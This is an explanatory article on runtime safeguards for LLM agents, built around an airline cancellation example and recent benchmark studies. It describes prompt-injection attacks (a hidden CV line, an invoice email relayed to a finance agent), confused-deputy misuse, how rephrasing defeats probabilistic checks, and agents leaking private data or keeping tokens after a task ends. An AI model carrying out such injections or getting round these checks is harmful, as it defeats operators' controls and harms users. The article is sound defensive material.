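# Runtime safeguards for LLM-driven systems: permissions, sandboxes, domain checks, formal verification, hallucination detection and output filters

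## How an LLM-driven system acts, and where a check can be placed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. An LLM-driven system is software in which a model's output determines what a user is told or what other programs do. Examples include a support assistant that can cancel bookings and a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands. Companies now use such systems in customer support, healthcare and software development, where a single wrong action can move money or expose a customer's data.

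A safeguard is any mechanism outside the model's own training that limits or checks what the system does. There are six main kinds:

- permissions, which are rules on which identity may perform which operation on which resource;
- sandboxes, which isolate a running process from files and networks it does not need;
- consistency checks, which test a proposed action or statement against the recorded facts and an explicit model of the field's rules;
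- formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a precise statement of what it must do;
- hallucination detection, which estimates whether a model has made a statement up;
- output filters, which block or edit text with forbidden content.

Engineers often call all six safeguards "guardrails", although they check different things at different times. A safeguard's place in the system and the information available to it there largely determine what it can stop.

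### The airline case

The running example follows the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, or standard test, that researchers use to compare models. The benchmark simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. One LLM acts as the service agent, with six tools for reading the database and six for changing it, while a second LLM plays the customer.

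Under the policy, the agent cannot help with a cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip, and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four conditions holds:

- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

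Strictly speaking, the 24-hour rule covers only the cancellation. The refund follows from the cancellation and goes to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

This case is constructed. A customer has signed in and owns the booking. The ticket is in economy and uninsured, the customer has not flown any part of the trip, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. The booking record gives a creation time of 15:00 on 12 May 2024, 72 hours before the benchmark's current time of 15:00 on 15 May. None of the four conditions holds, so the correct response is to decline. The customer writes that the booking is an hour old and asks for a refund, and the model proposes to cancel. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a similar task from the benchmark, in which a simulated user gives a false timestamp to obtain a cancellation that the policy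 forbids.

### One turn of the loop

Between the customer's message and the changed booking, the system goes through six steps.

1. **The message.** The customer types that the booking is an hour old and asks for the money back.
2. **The input.** The airline's program assembles one long text from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. In the template that Barres and colleagues print, the whole airline policy sits in this text, between two tags, below a few lines of instructions.
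3. **The proposal.** The model generates either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. A call to one of Anthropic's Claude models' tools carries, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the name of the tool and an identifier that later matches the result to the request. Here the tool is cancel_reservation and its argument is the booking number.
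4. **The execution.** Ordinary software receives the request and runs the function.
5. **The changed record.** The function sets the status of the booking to cancelled, and the refund follows.
6. **The reply.** The result of the call goes back into the conversation. The model, run again on the longer text, generates either another tool call or a message that the booking is cancelled and the money on its way.

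A real conversation passes through these steps several times. For instance, the policy requires the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This protects customers from an agent that has misunderstood them, but it offers no protection here, because this customer is happy to say yes.

The point between the third step and the fourth matters most for safeguards. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, in which the application receives the call from the model and then executes code on its own side. At that point the cancellation is only data, which another program can inspect and discard.

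The tool call itself looks harmless, though, because it contains only a valid function name and a valid booking number. The false claim about the date is not in the call, and a function that checks only whether the booking exists will execute it without an error.

### Why an instruction in the prompt does not enforce a rule

In the benchmark, the 24-hour rule exists only as a sentence in the model's input. The policy warns the agent, "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met" (the API is the interface through which tool calls reach the database). A sentence in the input changes how likely each output is, but it cannot rule any out. Enforcing a rule requires a program that intercepts the action and can block it.

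A rule in the prompt can fail because the model does not apply it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested agents on three benchmarks, including this one, and found violations in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were only in the prompt. A rule can also fail when the model applies it correctly to false information. In the airline case, the cancellation looks permissible because one hour is less than 24. Reddy and colleagues argue that better prompting cannot help against such deceptions, since the model has the rule but not the true state of the booking. This is slightly overstated, because a developer could add an instruction to look up the creation time before every cancellation, and a good model would usually follow it. But that instruction is also only text in the input, so the model may fail to apply it too.

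The written policy is still useful because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a model with the rule in its input can choose a permitted action without first having an action rejected.

Outsiders can also work against the developer's instructions through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model will process so that its output serves the attacker. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV that tells a recruitment system to approve them. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the attack works because current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

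David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. He advises putting more effort into safeguards that contain no LLM and constrain the system's actions, and relying less on keeping malicious text away from the model. The airline customer does something simpler than an injection by giving a false date. The message contains no planted instruction, so a detector that looks for one has nothing to find.

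### Four places for a check

**Before deployment**, engineers can examine the code of the cancellation function, the program that passes on tool calls, and any checking program they have written. They don't yet have a particular customer or booking to consider, so they study what the code does over whole classes of input, for which they can use formal verification as well as ordinary testing.

A sandbox is a check placed **around the process**. The operating system or a virtual machine limits which files, network addresses and system functions the software can reach while it runs. Because a sandbox only controls access to these resources, it cannot enforce a rule that depends on the details of a booking, such as its age.

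**Between the proposed call and its execution**, a program can inspect the request and decide whether it goes ahead. Such a program is a gate. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

In the airline case, the database state is the important input because it contains the true creation time, which the conversation does not. The gate changes no data and calls no other model. When it rejects a call, the tool does not run. The model receives the reason for the rejection instead of a result and can try something else. Permission checks, which mainly use the caller's identity, also run at this point, as do consistency checks on actions.

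Developers can also build the same test into the tool. In the benchmark's retail shop, the cancellation function first checks that the order is still pending and returns an error if it is not. Reddy and colleagues found that a separate gate added little when the tool already refused forbidden calls. They recommend leaving out the gate in that case, or putting the policy in the tool to begin with.

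Whether the airline can put a check in this third place depends on whose machine runs the tool. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's side. The airline can put any program in front of a client tool, but a gate in its code does not intercept the execution of a server tool.

A check can be placed **on the text going in or out**, to examine what the model is about to process or what the customer is about to see. Incoming text includes the customer's messages, documents and tool results, any of which can carry a prompt injection. Output filters and hallucination detectors mostly work on outgoing text, where a consistency check can also compare a statement in the reply with the booking record. However, a check on outgoing text is too late to prevent an action that the text reports. By the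 time the model generates "I have cancelled your booking", the database has already changed, and if the check blocks that sentence, the customer isn't told about the cancellation.

### Deterministic and probabilistic checks

A deterministic check applies a written rule with ordinary code. For example, a program can subtract a booking's creation time from the current time and compare the difference with 24 hours. It gives the same answer for the same record, however persuasively the customer writes. An engineer can read the rule and work out in advance how the program will handle future bookings.

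A probabilistic check estimates whether a message or action is safe. It may be a trained classifier that scores a message for signs of prompt injection, or a second LLM that receives the conversation and judges whether the proposed action looks acceptable. Hong and colleagues call these checks neural guardrails and rule-based checks symbolic guardrails. They argue that neural guardrails make bad actions less likely but cannot guarantee that none will occur, because nobody can derive a neural guardrail's verdict on a new input from a rule.

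Repeatability is therefore only part of the difference. Developers can make repeated runs much more alike by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. Reddy and colleagues still saw small shifts in their results at that setting, which they attributed to variation between runs. Even a classifier that always gave the same message the same score would give no assurance about a message worded differently. Hong and colleagues also count a system as probabilistic if an LLM writes the rules that ordinary code then enforces, because the uncertainty has only moved to an earlier step.

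Some rules have no deterministic test. The airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and recognizing an explicit request takes judgement about language. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace such a rule with a cruder one that a program can test, for example by blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". The business has to decide whether the added certainty is worth annoying customers.

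The difference matters most when someone is trying to get past the check. Rephrasing a request doesn't help a customer get past a comparison of two timestamps, but it can help against a probabilistic check. If a probabilistic check lets through 5% of the forbidden requests it examines, and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries 14 phrasings has about an even chance of success, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51. Real attempts are not independent, and a customer who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

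### Misses and false blocks

A check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action or statement that a safeguard was meant to stop but let through, such as the cancellation of the 72-hour-old booking. A false block is a legitimate action or statement that a safeguard stopped, as would happen if the same customer really had booked an hour ago and was refused the cancellation.

A check's miss rate and false-block rate need to be measured separately, and the number of legitimate requests strongly affects what share of its rejections are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed cancellations break the policy, and a check misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 95 forbidden cancellations and lets 5 through, but it also blocks 198 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only 95 of its 293 rejections are correct, a precision of about 32%.

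Deterministic checks also produce false blocks, because the rule itself can be badly written. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls that their gates rejected with the benchmark's reference solutions. Of the 42 calls that the baggage-allowance gate rejected, 40 were in the reference solutions, a precision of 5%. An operator with live customers has no reference solutions, so somebody has to review a sample of rejections by hand. That review will not find misses, which are calls the gate allowed but should have blocked.

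Developers also have to choose which error to accept when a check crashes. The gates of Reddy and colleagues are fail-open, meaning that if a gate crashes, the call goes through. This avoids refusing legitimate customers because of a bug in the gate, but it may let through a call that should have been blocked. A fail-closed gate rejects the call when it crashes, so a bug in the age calculation could halt every cancellation, including those of customers who booked an hour ago.

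## Deciding which failure each safeguard can catch

To protect an LLM-driven system, the developer first lists what must not happen, then assigns each item to a safeguard that receives the relevant information early enough to act on it.

Waiting for failures to become visible works poorly, because many never do. When Reddy and colleagues ran a cheap model on the airline tasks, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error. In those cases, an operator reading the log would think the task had gone well.

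### Writing the list

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation. The developer lists everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. The opposite of each value is a possible loss. The developer then works out which system behaviour could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes a requirement for each of those. The developer then turns each requirement into a specification precise enough for a program to enforce.

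Their example is a calendar assistant that moves clashing meetings and emails the people involved. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant mentions the appointment to colleagues when it reschedules a work meeting. Nobody attacked the system and every tool worked. The value is privacy, and the loss is a leak of private information. The requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details, and under the specification, an event's details are private from anyone who isn't attending.

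The same steps work for the airline. The airline values its fare rules, so one loss is a refund it does not owe. The assistant causes this loss when it cancels a booking when none of the four conditions holds, and the specification can test those conditions against fields in the booking record. Customers want their money back when the policy allows it, so wrongful refusals are also losses. Other passengers, who may never contact the assistant, want their own bookings left alone.

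A checklist of ways in which a tool call can go wrong helps to find items that are missing. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate with rules written in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They distinguish five types of forbidden call:

- the call does not fit the tool's interface, for example because a field is missing;
- the call conflicts with the current state, as when the flight has already departed;
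- an earlier step is missing, such as looking up the booking before changing it;
- the caller lacks authority, because the booking belongs to someone else or the customer has not confirmed the change;
- the policy forbids the action even with every other condition met.

The airline case belongs to the last type. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, most of them small, on *τ²-Bench* and found all five types among the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped. Missing authority was the most common, with 572 calls, while 313 broke an outright prohibition, mostly in the airline's rules. (One call can fall into several types.)

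These types cover only tool calls, which leaves a large gap. Sankar and colleagues tested attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply. In customer-service and travel conversations, 30.2% of these attacks succeeded with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

Some items deserve stricter treatment than others. In *AI Invariants Part 1*, Chris and Rich (2026) define a "security invariant" as a statement that always holds, with no exceptions even for the company's founder. They write the desired outcome as a plain-language policy, then look for a point in the software that can enforce it, ruling out classifiers built on language models. That standard allows "the assistant never cancels an ineligible booking" as an invariant but excludes "the assistant is always polite".

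Numbering the items also helps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a translation process that splits a written policy into numbered requirements and links each one to the rules that implement it. The links show which requirements have no rule and which rules have no stated reason. A developer can keep the same kind of record for safeguards, so that any item without a safeguard is at least a known gap.

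### Matching each item to a safeguard

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding whether a requirement suits a run-time check. A program must be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule must be exact, and the harm must be hard to remedy afterwards. As a worked example, Koch applies these criteria to an assistant that buys supplies for a company. The rule "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" suits a run-time check well, as does requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, audits and human review. Koch counts a run-time rule in the wrong place as a design failure even if it executes correctly. Nobody has yet tested the method on live systems.

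The table compares the six safeguards on the points that decide where an item belongs.

| Safeguard | Question it answers | What it reads | When it runs | Assurance | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | May this identity perform this operation on this resource? | Identity, operation, resource | Before the call executes | Deterministic, if every call passes through the check | Whether a permitted operation is right on this occasion |
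| Sandbox | May this process reach this file, address or system function? | The process's requests for those resources | While the process runs | Firm limits, if the isolation and its configuration are sound | What an allowed request means for the business |
| Consistency check | Does this action or statement agree with the records and the field's rules? | The proposed call or statement, the records, the domain model | Before the call executes or the reply goes out | Deterministic for the rules in the model | False records and rules that nobody wrote down |
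| Formal verification | Does the code meet its specification on every input covered? | Code and specification | Before deployment | Mathematical proof, under stated assumptions | Mistakes in the specification; whether a customer's claim is true |
| Hallucination detection | Is this statement made up or unsupported? | The statement and usually its sources | After the model generates the text | Probabilistic | Whether the sources are true |
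| Output filter | Does this text contain forbidden content? | The text | After the model generates the text | Deterministic for fixed patterns, probabilistic for classifiers | Whether harmless words describe a forbidden action |

The times in the table depend on what information each check needs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) likewise divides safety checks by when the facts for each kind of claim first become available.

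A safeguard marked "deterministic" in the assurance column can still be incorrect. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that enforces security policies with logical rules, and notes that these rules may still leave the policy incomplete.

Sandboxes limit the damage even after an attacker has corrupted the model's reasoning, according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The table does not show this advantage.

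*AgentTrust* (2026) illustrates what output filters overlook with the example of Llama Guard, a small language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Its verdict on a command that deletes every file on a computer depends on the surrounding text and does not account for the deletion being irreversible.

A product's name is a poor guide to which row of this table it belongs in. *guardscope* (2026) puts NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can moderate input and output text and check actions, in the same category as Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data. A buyer learns more by asking what a product reads and when it reads it.

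### The airline case before all six safeguards

The customer has asked for a refund on a booking made 72 hours ago, which they say they made an hour ago, and the model has proposed cancelling it.

The permission check allows the call because the customer has signed in, owns the booking and may cancel their own bookings. The sandbox allows the connection because the cancellation tool contacts only the booking database, at an allowed address. Formal verification does not prevent the cancellation either. The engineers have proved that the function cancels the booking it receives, sends the refund to the original payment method and changes no other booking. The proof also holds for an ineligible booking, because the specification leaves the eligibility check to the caller.

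The model's message reads, "Since you booked an hour ago, I can cancel this for you." The hallucination detector passes the message as supported because the customer said in the conversation that the booking was an hour old. The output filter finds no insults, card numbers or instructions for anything dangerous.

The consistency check reads the creation time from the booking record and calculates that the booking is 72 hours old. It finds that the other three conditions also fail and rejects the call.

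Each of the other five safeguards correctly checked what it was designed to check, so tuning them would not help. A stricter output filter would block more harmless messages and still pass this one.

Engineers could extend two of these safeguards to catch this case. If they gave the hallucination detector the booking record as a source, it could flag the false date, though only probabilistically. If they added the four conditions to the specification, the proof would fail until someone added an eligibility test to the function. Either change would add a comparison with the airline's own records and rules, which the consistency check provides.

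A good model may also avoid the mistake without help. In one task in SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a page of results from a policy-enforcement project, the user claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows that the booking is 13 days old. Claude Opus 4.5, with the policy only in its prompt, left the booking unchanged in all five trials. That is encouraging, but five trials give little evidence of how often it would fail over thousands of conversations.

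### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose instead that the customer is telling the truth and the record gives a creation time of 14:00 on 15 May, an hour ago. The policy allows the cancellation, and so do all six safeguards. The cases below each change one fact in this example to show what the other safeguards are for.

**The booking belongs to someone else.** The customer has mistyped the booking number, or guessed one. The permission check stops the call because the signed-in customer is not the owner. A gate that checked only the four cancellation conditions would approve it, since this booking is also an hour old. One gate can run both tests, but a developer who remembers to check only the dates leaves other passengers' bookings open to cancellation. Of the calls that Sankar and colleagues stopped on the benchmark, 268 acted on something the customer did not own.

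**The tool contacts an unknown server.** An attacker has tampered with a software library that the cancellation tool uses, and the library now also tries to send the customer's details to an outside address. The sandbox blocks the connection. The permission and consistency checks don't catch the attack because they examine only the call, which is valid, and the engineers' proof doesn't cover it because the proof assumes the library works correctly.

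The refund code has a bug that refunds the full price to each card when a customer pays partly by credit card and partly by gift card. The request looks normal at run time, but formal verification catches the bug before deployment because the engineers cannot prove that the refund equals the amount paid. Ordinary testing might also find it if someone thought to test a split payment.

**The reply contains an invented offer.** After a correct cancellation, the model adds that the customer can rebook the same flight at the old price until Friday. The hallucination detector flags this because nothing in the policy, the record or the conversation supports it. The consistency check cannot catch it because the domain model has no rule about rebooking prices.

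**The reply contains a full card number.** The model confirms the refund and prints the customer's full credit card number. The reply matches the payment record, so a hallucination detector passes it. An output filter that matches card numbers removes the digits.

### How many requirements a program can enforce

Developers often skip the list. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security and safety of agents (LLM-driven systems that can call tools). Of these, 49 (61%) stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour. In one of them, AgentHarm, agents are supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, although their instructions never say that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 (24%) gave only vague goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what "unsafe" means.

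Only seven of the benchmarks had requirements precise enough to verify, and in two of those the requirements applied only to individual tasks. The other five all tested agents built for one field, where a limited set of tasks and tools makes it possible to list the rules in advance. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for such agents had no general rules precise enough to verify.

Leaving rules unstated can also make the test inconsistent. When Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for sales and customer-management agents, they found two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. Under the benchmark's scoring, the agent had to refuse one as a privacy violation and answer the other, so no single rule fits both.

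Benchmarks show what researchers pay attention to. The 61% is therefore not an estimate of how many companies run agents without written rules.

In their second study, Hong and colleagues asked how many precise requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They used *τ²-Bench*, CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (an assistant for electronic medical records). Removing sentences that only gave information or that no agent could act on left 126 requirements, and code could enforce 93 of them (74%).

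| Benchmark | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |

The medical figures need some caution because MedAgentBench had no safety policy. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to generate one, which gave 50 requirements, and added 38 from an automated hazard analysis. A hospital might well set different requirements. Without MedAgentBench, the share rises to 59 of 69, or 86%, but that figure covers only two policies.

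Some requirements were also counted as "enforceable" even though the researchers had no working check for them. Ten of the medical requirements needed expert knowledge they did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The percentages count every requirement equally, but the quarter that code cannot enforce could include those whose violation would do the most harm.

Hong and colleagues considered six mechanisms, which they illustrate with an airline agent:

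- API validation tests the inputs of a call before the tool runs, for instance by checking that the person cancelling is the person on the ticket.
- A schema constraint rejects any model output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer.
- Temporal logic expresses rules about order, such as blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in.
- Information-flow control restricts where data can go, which can keep other passengers' details from reaching the model.
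- User confirmation makes the program, and not the model, ask the customer for a "yes" before a cancellation.
- A response template replaces the model's own wording with a fixed text, such as a standard cancellation summary.

The test of the booking's age is API validation, and so are most of the others. API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in *τ²-Bench*, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates brought the total to 95%. Only five requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build. A response template with a fixed cancellation summary would have prevented both the invented offer and the printed card number.

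In a third study, the same team found no loss of task success when they added such checks.

### Rules that call for judgement

Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements. Some concerned tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant stay neutral. Some prohibited the agent from making things up. Others set a procedure, such as collecting the customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest relied on common sense, such as the airline's rule on when to offer compensation.

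Procedure is on this list, even though temporal logic deals with order, because the booking procedure concerns the order of questions in a conversation, which is harder for a program to record than the order of tool calls. *PolicyGuide* (2026) makes some progress on this later. It describes a system that tracks how far each request has got and guides the agent through missing steps before it attempts a change.

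A developer can use another model to check rules about meaning, preferably by asking it a narrow question. In *Sapien* (2026), the user asks an agent to summarize a file and email the summary to Alice. Ordinary code allows only one email, and only to Alice's address. A model then receives the file and the draft and answers only yes or no to whether the summary is faithful. Hidden text in the file could still trick the model into approving an unfaithful summary, but the code would let the email go only to Alice.

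The alternative is to reword the rule so that code can check it. Hong and colleagues describe both stricter and looser rewordings. A stricter version of the booking procedure would split the work between two agents, with the first only collecting the customer's details before handing over to the second. This enforces the order but requires redesigning the system. A looser version of the compensation rule checks for one exact word, so it rejects customers who ask for "something to make up for this". *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports the same weakness in a published encoding of the airline policy, which searches messages for lists of keywords and can fail when a customer uses different words.

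Rewording a rule can also lose its purpose. *interwhen* (2026) gives "Respond as soon as possible" as an example of a fuzzy rule. This could become "send a first reply within 30 seconds", which a program can test easily, but an automatic "please wait" would satisfy it. Koch therefore recommends checking whether the new rule still means the same as the old one.

Someone also has to decide which rules are precise enough to check in code, and current evidence is against leaving this entirely to a model. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), GPT-4o classed 41 of 231 regulatory requirements as decidable by a program, while a Llama model classed 145 that way. On 73 rules for agents, GPT-4o classed 62 as decidable and Llama only 48. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on the agent rules, the labels they agreed on were right only 83% of the time because the models tended to make the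 same mistakes.

Sankar and colleagues used a model to draft their rules and then corrected the drafts by hand. They warn that their proofs do not catch errors or omissions made at this stage. If the reviewer did not notice that a draft rule omitted the 24-hour limit, the gate would approve cancelling the 72-hour-old booking, and every proof about the gate would still hold.

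## Setting permissions: who may call what, and on whose behalf

In the airline case, the permission check determines whether the signed-in customer (the identity) may call cancel_reservation (the operation) on a single booking (the resource). It compares these three with a written policy and returns "allow" or "deny".

Two long-standing principles of computer security apply here. Under least privilege, every person and program has only the rights that their work requires. An assistant that answers questions about bookings needs to read them but not cancel them. Under complete mediation, every request is checked for permission. A strict policy on cancel_reservation achieves little if the assistant also has a tool that runs any command on the booking database, because the model can then cancel a booking without calling cancel_reservation.

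### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives rights to roles and assigns people to those roles. For example, an airline might let supervisors cancel any booking but give check-in staff no right to cancel. Such rules are short and easy to review, but they cannot limit each customer to their own bookings, because all customers share the same role.

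Attribute-based access control adds conditions on properties of the person, the resource or the circumstances. For example, a rule can require that the signed-in customer owns the booking. The decision depends on data, so a wrong entry in the owner field produces a wrong decision.

A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. When the customer opens a booking, the airline's server could issue a token for cancelling that booking, and the cancellation tool would accept only such tokens. The tool would not need to look up the caller in a list, because holding the token is enough. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different.

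The following policy for the airline is written in Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for permission rules. Cedar calls the identity the "principal".

```
// Customers may cancel their own bookings.
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"cancel_reservation",
  resource is Reservation
)
when { resource.owner == principal };

// Supervisors may cancel any booking.
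permit (
  principal in Role::"supervisor",
  action == Action::"cancel_reservation",
  resource is Reservation
);

// Customers with a locked account may cancel nothing.
forbid (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"cancel_reservation",
  resource
)
when { principal.accountLocked };
```

Cedar allows a request only if a permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The customer in the airline case owns the booking and has an unlocked account, so Cedar allows the cancellation, which is the correct access decision.

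### The confused deputy

Permission rules can be correct and still fail when a program acts for somebody else. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory, and users could give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

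University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how capabilities fix this. The program that launches the compiler uses its own limited rights to open the debugging file, then passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler never receives a file name to open with its broader rights, so a user who cannot open the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

LLM agents often hold broad rights and act for people who have fewer. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition for this setting. If R is the set of permitted pairs of identity and resource, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

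(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. The airline has the same problem if its assistant uses a service account that can cancel any booking. A customer who types a stranger's booking number can then cancel the stranger's trip, unless the system also checks whether that customer is allowed to.

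With agents, the request may not come from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack through a company's inbox. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling but has no way to detect that the request came from an email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so the finance agent is likely to comply.

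### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act with the user's rights, with an identity of its own, or with short-lived rights for one task.

Giving the agent the user's rights is the simplest arrangement, and it prevents the salary problem because the agent can reach only what the user can. But those rights cover far more than any one task needs. An airline customer can usually change the account's email address, spend loyalty points and cancel every booking, so an injected instruction could make the agent do all of these too. Actions that the model chose would also appear in the logs under the customer's name.

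If the agent has its own identity, its actions appear separately in the logs, and the airline can switch it off without locking anyone's account. This suits work that isn't done for a particular customer, such as a nightly report on cancelled flights. In customer service, it creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, because the agent needs access to everyone's bookings. The airline can prevent this by allowing a call only if both the agent and the customer have the right to make it.

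Permissions limit the damage most when they cover only one task. The airline's server could issue a token that allows one cancellation of one booking within the next ten minutes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes something similar in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the agent's virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for that session. The token can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

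Short-lived rights take more work to manage. Someone has to decide what each task needs, and a token may outlive its task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a working token after the user has cancelled the job. An expiry time limits this problem, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that withdrawing a permission also interrupt agents already at work, since a check at the start of a long task would miss the change. Tokens can also be stolen, and if holding one is enough to use it, the thief can use it from elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every step in a chain of agents carry cryptographic proof that its authority traces back to a human's grant. In *DelegateGuard*, an agent that hands work to another can pass on fewer rights than it holds but never more, which would have kept the finance agent's task read-only.

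A short-lived token suits cancellations best, provided the server issues it based on the signed-in session and not on anything in the conversation. The token does not help against the false date, because the customer is entitled to one for the booking no matter how old the booking is.

### Policy engines in front of the tools

A policy engine evaluates permission rules outside the application that needs the answer, and it can act as a gate between a model and its tools. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes AWS's version, which checks every tool call at a gateway against Cedar policies. Before a policy takes effect, an automated analysis looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect. The paper's example is a clinic's scheduling agent, with rules that let patients see only their own records. The account is the vendor's own and gives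 no figures for how many harmful calls the gateway stops or how many legitimate ones it refuses.

A fixed policy has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is usually broader than any one task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fits the policy to the task instead. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments, and it blocks calls that match no rule. An LLM drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

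Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent emails to the user on Slack, so the LLM proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the LLM narrows the rule so that the agent can message only the user. If one of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may lead the LLM to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

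Progent therefore checks each policy change the LLM proposes. It compares the old and new policies using a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once. If the new policy allows only what the old one allowed, the change takes effect automatically, but any expansion needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the policy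 changes were expansions.

The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Progent also does nothing about harmful text in a reply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

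In the airline case, a Progent rule could restrict cancel_reservation to the customer's own booking number, but it could not check the booking's age because the call does not include that information.

### Tracking where data came from

Progent's rules check the arguments of a call, but not where those arguments came from. Information-flow control adds a check on origin by labelling data and carrying the labels along as the system uses it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way.

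In FIDES, each piece of data has a label for trust and a label for secrecy. If an agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. The secrecy label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and for a combination it is the intersection of the sets. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

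Two policies use the labels. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Information may go out only to people allowed to read it.

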